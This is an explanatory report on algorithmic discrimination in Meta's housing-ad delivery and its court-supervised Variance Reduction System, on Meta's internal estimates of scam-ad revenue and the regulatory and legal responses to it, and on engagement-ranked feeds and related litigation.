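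A fine of that size is unlikely to deter anyone, but the department could also use the lawsuit as leverage. Under the settlement, Meta had to stop offering the look-alike tool for housing ads and build a new delivery system by the end of 2022. If the two sides could not agree on how well the system had to work, the settlement would lapse and the case would go ahead.

### How the Variance Reduction System adjusts delivery

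Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares the make-up of the audience an ad has reached so far with the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The audience reached is counted in **impressions**, or times the ad appeared on a screen. In the eligible audience, people who saw more ads in the past 30 days count for more.

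The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of impressions. If women make up 55% of the eligible audience but receive 85% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (30% + 30%), or 30%. Closing the gap would mean moving 30% of all impressions from women to men.

To shrink the gap, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that can be above or below 1. In the logging example, a multiplier of 1.2 for the woman raises the ad's total value to 1.2 × 0.015 + 0.005, or 0.023, which beats the shoe shop's 0.022. The system measures the variance again as the ad runs and adjusts the bids. This is more practical than fixing one weight in advance, because the system can correct a weight that turns out to be wrong.

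The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the individual viewer and the latest variance figures for the whole ad. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race. For the variance figures, Meta uses the sex that people give in their profiles. It estimates race as probabilities from surnames and postal codes, then adds noise to protect privacy. The agreement limits both kinds of data to group totals.

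For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the targets require a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81% of ads. Variance is measured against the audience the advertiser chose, so a landlord who targets a mostly white area will still reach mostly white people.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, and could not run test ads or look inside Meta's systems. In a report that the Department of Justice published, the firm explains that it supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset it created because detailed data were not available.

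### What an independent audit found

Imana and colleagues ran the tests that Guidehouse could not. They placed pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. None of the ads was actually for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each cost $20, ran for a day and targeted a list of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

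The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in every test with it. The results without the system show that the skew Ali and colleagues measured in 2019 had not gone away. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that had the system switched on. This method almost guarantees that those ads look close to the baseline. But it does not explain why ads for things as different as hair products and golf reached such similar audiences with the system on, so the system probably does work by the settlement's measure.

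With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost advertisers 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so Meta had reduced the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

The settlement's terms allow this, along with two other shortcuts:

- An ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman counts as perfectly balanced, because the targets measure impressions.
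- Each ad counts once, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions alone. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44% of the people who saw it were Black. The share was 55 to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65% when they declared no category. They tested only one product this way, but the result suggests that the system had much less effect on job and credit ads, which no court oversaw.

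They also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among four separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement's four-year term ended on 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or a replacement. Public reporting had dwindled well before then. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024. In January 2026, the prosecutors' page on Meta's compliance still listed its latest update as January 2025.

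The settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system, though Meta can continue to do so. The government permanently gave up its claims over what Meta did before the settlement, but its promise not to bring new suits over the same practices lasted only for the settlement's term. That term has ended, so the government could sue over how Meta delivers housing ads today.

### Liability without a guilty mind

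The Justice Department's 2022 complaint used two theories of discrimination. **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and it usually depends on intent. **Disparate impact** means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact for employment in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one, and for housing in 2015.

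A disparate-impact case under the Fair Housing Act normally has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The defendant may then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest as well. None of these steps requires proof of anyone's intent at the company, or of any knowledge attributed to the software.

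Paired ads provide the kind of evidence required at the first step because they separate the effect of delivery from the advertiser's choices. At the second step, a company can raise the defence based on users' behaviour and argue that relevant ads serve everyone. The audit's simpler method matters at the third step because it suggests that a platform could narrow the gap and still reach more people than Meta's system does. However, splitting a budget by race means sorting people by race, which might itself lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

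American employment law mainly covers employers, unions and employment agencies, and it is less clear whether it covers platforms that deliver job ads. An employer that targeted everyone could face a claim over an audience it did not choose and perhaps never saw. Platforms have also relied on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what others post. Ali and colleagues argue that this protection is weaker for ad delivery because the platform itself chooses who sees the ad.

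### Complaints in Washington and Europe

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, is testing the argument about delivery in a lawsuit it filed against Meta in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. It alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users. The suit relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. Three of the researchers behind the 2025 audit had already examined college ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

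On 24 July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss any part of the case. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* reports that the court called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims. The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not decide whether they are true. The case was still open in September 2025, and no final judgment appears to have followed.

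European law's close equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, applied it to Facebook's job ads on 10 October 2025 and found that the system treated users differently by sex. The campaign group Global Witness and two women's organisations had brought the complaint, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Defender recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory but did not fine the company, and Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already ruled against Meta over job ads in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Institute for Human Rights found Meta guilty of gender-based discrimination*.

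### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That makes a new federal case against Meta's delivery system unlikely for now, even though the settlement no longer prevents one.

An executive order cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, so private groups and states can still bring such claims. Outsiders can also gather some of the evidence cheaply. Imana and colleagues used only tools open to ordinary advertisers and paid $20 for each ad. But they could not see the bids, the multipliers or Meta's estimates of race, and a private plaintiff would need a court order to get that data.

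## Scam advertisements and the cost of removing them

Researchers who audit Meta's ad delivery have to work out from the outside what the system does, but much of the evidence on scam ads comes from Meta's own staff. In November and December 2025, Reuters described internal documents, written over about four years, in which employees measured fraudulent advertising and discussed how much to spend on stopping it. Meta replied that the documents "present a selective view" of its work against fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the reports, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

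### What Meta's staff estimated

In late 2024 Meta staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos, banned medical products and other banned goods. By a narrower estimate, Meta showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

Meta therefore earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time it showed such an ad. If one showing in a million led to somebody being cheated out of $2,000 (an invented rate), users would lose a fifth of a cent per showing, more than Meta earned. In May 2025 Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

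Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true number to be lower, but declined to give it. Stone also said the company made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and then spent the money. The $7 billion figure is a safer basis for calculation because it covers only ads with clear signs of fraud.

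Stone also told Reuters that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to a company statement quoted in *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*. It also took down 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres.

These figures are hard to compare with the documents. One ad can appear thousands of times, so the 159 million ads removed can't be subtracted from the 15 billion daily showings. Fewer reports may mean fewer scams, or that people have stopped reporting them. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scam messages, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

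### A ban only at 95% certainty

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that chance was at least 95%. Any such system needs a threshold, because the software will sometimes be wrong and a ban could ruin an honest shop. A company that wants to keep its expected costs down should ban when

q × L > (1 − q) × B

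where q is the chance of fraud, L is the cost of leaving a fraudster in place and B is the cost of banning an honest advertiser. This is the same as banning when q is above B ÷ (B + L). A threshold of 95% therefore implies that B is 19 times L.

The probability of fraud at which a company should ban an advertiser depends on whose losses it counts. Suppose that a mistaken ban costs $10,000 and a typical fraudster takes $40,000 from users. If the company counts the users' losses, it should ban any advertiser that is at least 20% likely to be a fraudster. If it counts only its own revenue, it has no reason to ban a paying fraudster unless the fraud drives away users or other advertisers. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scams that impersonated celebrities and big brands, and one document from that year noted that such scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures.

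Meta was also more lenient with big spenders. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could get more than 500 strikes without being shut down. This leniency makes sense if B rises with an advertiser's spending, but a large fraudster also reaches more victims.

### Penalty bids

In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids" for advertisers that its software rated as suspicious, but not suspicious enough to ban. These advertisers had to pay more to win the auction for each advertising slot. Stone said the aim was to make them less competitive, and that scam reports fell in tests and total revenue dropped slightly.

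Suppose a suspected scammer used to win 1,000 ad slots at $1 each. With the penalty, it wins 600 at $1.50 each. Users see 40% fewer of its ads, while Meta's income from it drops by only 10%, from $1,000 to $900.

A penalty bid resembles a tax on pollution, but the company that sells the advertising space sets the rate and keeps the money. The charge would reflect the harm only if it matched victims' expected losses. A higher price removes the least profitable scams first. If one scam earns $1.20 from each slot and another earns $5, a price of $1.50 stops only the first.

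Reuters gives the example of Beijing Tengze Technology, which was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and began charging the company more. Meta says it later cut ties. A reporter who tried to visit the company's registered address found that the address did not exist.

### The limit on lost revenue

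In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a document from February. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it thought carried higher legal risk, so the team could have cut less than 4% of that income before reaching the limit. Revenue lost from blocking honest ads by mistake also counted towards the limit.

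Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge seems to have treated it as firmer, writing to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Unlike the news feed's minimum level of accuracy, this constraint protected the objective, revenue, from the people trying to reduce the side effects of pursuing it.

Meta's handling of advertising from China suggests that it could have removed many more scam ads. In 2024 its advertising revenue from China was $18.4 billion, and staff calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. After what a document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share was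 back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

Meta planned to slowly reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. One document recorded a concern that sudden cuts could upset the company's business projections.

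### How one click leads to more scam ads

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them. This happens because the auction uses predicted clicks. Suppose an investment scammer bids $1 per click against a shoe ad worth 1.7 cents per showing. A typical user has a 0.5% chance of clicking, so the scam ad is worth half a cent and loses. For someone who clicked on a similar ad last week, the predicted chance might be 3%, which makes the scam ad worth 3 cents, and it wins. A penalty would then have to cut the ad's value by over 40% to stop it from winning.

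The software records the same click whether the user buys a real product or loses his savings. The loss often happens later and elsewhere, such as in a WhatsApp group run by the scammers. As with the skewed job ads, scam ads can reach gullible people without anyone at Meta deciding to target them.

### What penalty would change the decision

A company that counted only revenue would behave in these ways unless it expected a large enough penalty. Meta's staff compared the revenue from scam ads with the likely penalties. In one document, they anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they concluded that the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from legally risky scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The second document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending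 regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

The broker's deterrence condition is simpler for Meta, which has no professional licence to lose. Leaving reputation aside, only the expected fine counts against the yearly gain. If that gain is $7 billion, a $1 billion fine is too small to deter Meta, even if it is certain to come every year.

That overstates the gain, because Meta could sell the space to other advertisers if it removed the scams. If those advertisers paid 80% as much, keeping the scams would be worth only $1.4 billion a year.

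| What others would pay for the space | Yearly gain from keeping scams | Penalty needed if certain | If 50% likely | If 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion | $70 billion |
| 80% as much | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $14 billion |
| 90% as much | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $7 billion |

A fine of $1 billion a year that was certain to be imposed would be enough only in the last row, where it would still deter at any probability above 70%. The table is also based on a penalty for each year of scam ads. If a case takes four years and covers four years of conduct, the penalty needs to be four times as large.

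In a different estimate, Meta's staff put the cost of checking every advertiser's identity at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers, which would be up to $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Another internal analysis found that Meta could lose up to $9.3 billion if rules in Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses. Both are upper estimates, but they suggest that a duty to compensate victims in those markets alone might come close to making worldwide checks worthwhile for Meta.

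The $1 billion forecast may also be out of date. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about user data privacy. In August the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it designed its platforms to addict children. Neither case was about scams, but a 28% yearly chance of a $25 billion penalty would have an expected cost equal to the full $7 billion.

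### Taiwan's fine for every ad

Taiwan tried a much stronger deterrent. In 2023 it ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and Meta asked for more time. In 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. With a fine that large, an ad that earns $1,000 is not worth running if the chance of a fine is above about 0.6%. Meta rushed to comply after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying.

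Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads fell by 96%. In Meta's own tests in places where verification was compulsory, including Taiwan, it immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29%. The ministry's figure covers one type of scam and reflects other measures, such as software that Taiwan developed to scan ads. The ministry fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of penalties probably had more effect than the fines themselves.

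When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed that advertiser's ads more often in other countries. Staff noticed that this recovered much of the lost revenue but also moved some of the harm to those countries. The system behaved as optimisers do, taking the next best option when the best one was blocked.

Japan relied on a weaker check. Its regulators searched Meta's public ad library to see how common scams were. Meta's staff identified the search terms people used there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, aiming to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they were finding none for days at a time, and Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared. Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as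 the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but the regulators were using the searches to estimate how common all scam ads were, and the results were no longer representative once Meta had cleaned them up for those particular terms.

Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million over fraudulent ads, according to Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*. Meta would earn that amount from higher-risk scam ads in about two weeks. Thailand plans to require identity checks before platforms publish ads, starting on 1 November 2026.

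### Section 230 and software that writes ads

In the United States, victims who sue a platform first have to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A website that hosts a libellous letter generally isn't liable for it, although a newspaper that printed the same letter could be. The protection does not cover material that the platform helped to create, because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content.

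Plaintiffs argue that Meta's tools help write fraudulent ads. One of them, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images for an ad. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried it in November 2025 with test ads that asked people if they wanted a 10% weekly return, which would compound to over 14,000% a year. Meta's system offered ten variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a "proven system". He declined them and ran his own version, which appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users.

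On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, in California, decided two cases that tested this argument. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on ads that led to WhatsApp groups. They alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools to mix, format and write the ads (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Seeborg held that Section 230 would not protect Meta if this was true. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial professionals complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads that used their faces. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers had supplied the content and the tools for spreading it were neutral.

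On this reasoning, Meta may be liable when its software writes a fraudulent sentence but not when its software finds the person most likely to believe it. A victim may well think the targeting did more damage. Meta could also object to the distinction. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* points out that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest, and courts have called other tools neutral for that reason. The best answer is probably that the fraudulent sentence did not exist until Meta's software wrote it.

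Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software rather than a person had reviewed the ads. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) criticises him for not explaining when a machine can be said to know something. Penalty bids make that question easier to answer in some cases, because a company whose software rates an advertiser as 90% likely to be a fraudster, and charges it extra for that reason, has at least acted on a suspicion.

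Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026, because federal securities law bars suits of this type under state law when they concern false statements that led people to buy shares. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities law. In August Meta invoked Section 230 again in *Suddeth*, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

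### Whether Meta promised to act

Christopher Calise bought a car assembly kit through a scam ad on Facebook and complained. Facebook removed the ad, but the advertiser returned under a new name, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. In a 2021 lawsuit, Calise and other users argue that Meta broke a promise in its terms of service to take appropriate action against harmful content.

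A trial judge dismissed the whole case under Section 230 in 2022. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the contract claims but not the claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, as Courthouse News reported. A duty that comes from Meta's own promise does not depend on treating Meta as the publisher of another party's ad. The appeals court did not decide whether Meta's terms were an enforceable promise.

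Judges in the same district have since read the terms differently. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White called the provisions "unambiguous and well-defined promises", according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. Six months later, in *Bouck*, Seeborg found that they were only aspirations. White's ruling is now before the Ninth Circuit, where Meta argues that it never promised the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Meta did not promise that, but *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the users accuse Meta of knowingly letting scammers stay for profit. Meta could stop doing that without catching every scam.

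### Suits over what Meta told the public

Since the Reuters reports, governments and a consumer group have sued Meta under laws against deceiving consumers. The US Virgin Islands sued first, in December 2025. The suits focus partly on what Meta itself, rather than an advertiser, said about safety. No court appears to have tested the allegations at trial.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued Meta in Washington, D.C., on 21 April on behalf of local Facebook users. It alleges that Meta misleads people into believing that it vets every ad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused of Promoting Scam Ads to Mislead Facebook Users* (2026). Meta has raised Section 230 in its defence.

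In California, Santa Clara County Counsel (2026) announced a suit on 11 May alleging that Meta knowingly facilitates and profits from scam ads. The suit relies on state laws against unfair competition and false advertising. The county argues that scammers also harm honest small businesses by denying them fair access to customers.

On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. The state alleges that Meta helped create and target fraudulent ads, including one that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). It also alleges that Meta knowingly used its data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people, a stronger claim than the documents' remark that personalisation sends more scams to those who click. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said the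 attorney general had refused to discuss its protections and had hired an outside law firm that ignored them.

The Rhode Island and Santa Clara complaints repeat figures that Reuters had already published, so they do not independently confirm those figures. If the cases survive Meta's attempts to have them dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand the documents themselves and the corrected estimate that Stone declined to give.

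Rhode Island wants Meta to repay consumers, give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor. Giving up profits would not by itself deter a company that expected to lose only half of such cases, because it would keep the profits from the rest. The state is also asking for a civil penalty for each violation, so the total would grow with the number of scam ads, as Taiwan's fine does.

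## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media feeds mix ads, including scam ads, with posts from friends, news pages and strangers. Nobody pays to place most of those posts, so platforms rank them mainly by **engagement**, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Users who engage more tend to stay longer, so platforms can show them more ads. In March 2026 a jury held two companies liable for designing platforms that addicted a child.

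### How a feed picks its first post

When someone opens an app, a predictive model estimates the chance that this user will like, share or comment on each available post. Other software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁ × chance of a like) + (w₂ × chance of a comment) + (w₃ × chance of a share) + …

Further terms may cover clicks, or watching for longer than a set time. Posts with the highest scores go to the top.

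In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.245 | 0.375 |
| A row about a new bus lane | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.180 | 0.700 |

The predictions are the same at both weights, but the photos come first at the lower weight and the argument comes first at the higher one. The order changes when the weight on comments passes about 4.2. A comment counts the same whether it is a compliment or an insult.

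Twitter, now called X, published its ranking weights in April 2023. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with 75. A report to Twitter counted −369, so even a 0.1% chance of a report lowered a tweet's score by 0.37. A platform can therefore include some harms in the objective, but a penalty for reports covers only harms that users notice and report.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, explains why such formulas favour emotional posts. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so a model can predict them more easily. These reactions then become training data for the next version of the model, which finds more posts of the same kind.

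### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said this would be better for users' well-being, even if they spent less time on the site. The company also worried that people were commenting and posting less, which could hurt its business. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like earned a post one point and a substantial comment earned it 30.

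Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties had responded to the algorithm by posting more outrage. One Polish party told the company that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. This is weak evidence, because a party has a reason to blame someone else for its tone. The researchers also found that misinformation and toxic material were unusually common among reshared posts.

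Facebook staff proposed that the software stop favouring posts predicted to spread through long chains of resharing, a change they expected to help users. Facebook made the change for political and health posts in 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other posts if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, a measure that Facebook had presented as good for users.

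According to The Washington Post, Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. Facebook's spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is true, but it does not explain why Facebook kept the weight above zero for three years.

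### What Twitter's ranking added

Angry posts might do well because people choose to follow angry accounts. To separate that choice from the effect of ranking, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users. Their 2023 paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2025.

Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

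Milli and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
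| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet that the algorithm picked would be angrier than about 77% of those in the newest-first feed. Users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which made them both happier and angrier.

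Ranking by what people say they want can also show them less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues sorted the same tweets by participants' stated preferences and got a calmer, less partisan feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might do better.

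The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets, so the participants' own politics probably do not explain the main findings.

### Whether feeds change people

An angry tweet may annoy someone only briefly. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested for lasting effects during the 2020 American election by moving some Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. They found no significant change in affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party). Milli and colleagues point out that if ranking rewards angry posts, people write more of them, and that an experiment on individual users cannot detect this effect because the extra posts also appear in newest-first feeds.

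Later results are mixed. In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, but turning it off did not shift opinions the other way, perhaps because users kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Neither change significantly altered affective polarisation.

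Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but it suggests that the choice of posts to demote matters more than whether an algorithm ranks the feed.

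The evidence that social media harms well-being is also weaker than public debate suggests. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. An index of emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined experiments on giving up social media and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Lerman thinks engagement ranking contributes to mental illness among adolescents, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes it.

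Most participants in these studies were adults, and the well-being experiments removed whole platforms rather than changing the ranking. Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If 1% of users became worse off by three standard deviations, a very large amount, and the rest were unaffected, the average effect would be only 0.03 SD. Most experiments would miss an effect that small, but this hypothetical example is not evidence that such harm occurs. A court, however, must decide whether a product harmed one particular person.

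### Design decisions and publishing decisions

K.G.M., a young woman whom the California courts identify by her initials, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this damaged her mental health. Lawyers chose her case as a bellwether, a test case whose result helps resolve many similar ones. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

The remaining defendants, Meta and Google, relied on Section 230's protection for content that other people post. On 5 November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to dismiss the case (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). She distinguished decisions about publishing content, such as carrying a post or arranging a collection of posts, from decisions about product design. Design decisions cover features that affect how a person uses the platform whatever the posts contain, such as infinite scroll, which removes the end of the page,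 and autoplay, which starts the next video.

Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to watch content, so any harm came from the content. Kuhl replied that a feature can cause harm of its own even if the user would not have used the platform without the content. A cinema with hidden exits could likewise be liable for the resulting harm, whatever film it was showing.

Ranking is harder to classify than scrolling, because its whole purpose is to choose posts. In the bus lane example, raising the weight on comments may keep a user online longer, but it does so by showing different posts. The plaintiffs nevertheless counted recommendation systems among the harmful features, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. In a brief for a different case, *Patterson v. Meta*, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) objects that plaintiffs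 are relabelling publishing decisions as design choices.

Meta also argued under the First Amendment that the lawsuit attacked its choices about how to organise and present speech. Kuhl rejected this too, because she did not consider endless scrolling comparable to an editor's selection. In *Meta v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, a federal judge went further and held that the feed algorithms themselves are not protected expression. That ruling is on appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

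In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court reached a similar result by the opposite reasoning. It held that Section 230 does not cover recommendations because they are the platform's own expression (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*). This reasoning has a drawback for plaintiffs, because the First Amendment usually protects a company's own expression.

### What the jury blamed the companies for

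On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found Meta and Google liable for negligence and for failing to warn users. It decided that their negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm and awarded her $3 million in damages. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", as Hilbert reports, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

Juries do not give reasons, but Kuhl had repeatedly told this one not to consider content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, which left the companies' own decisions. Negligence depends on what a company knew or should have known, and in California "malice" can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. In effect, the wrong was designing a product to hold attention and keeping it that way after learning what it did to children. The verdict did not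 condemn any particular weight in a ranking formula, but the companies were liable even if their software worked as intended.

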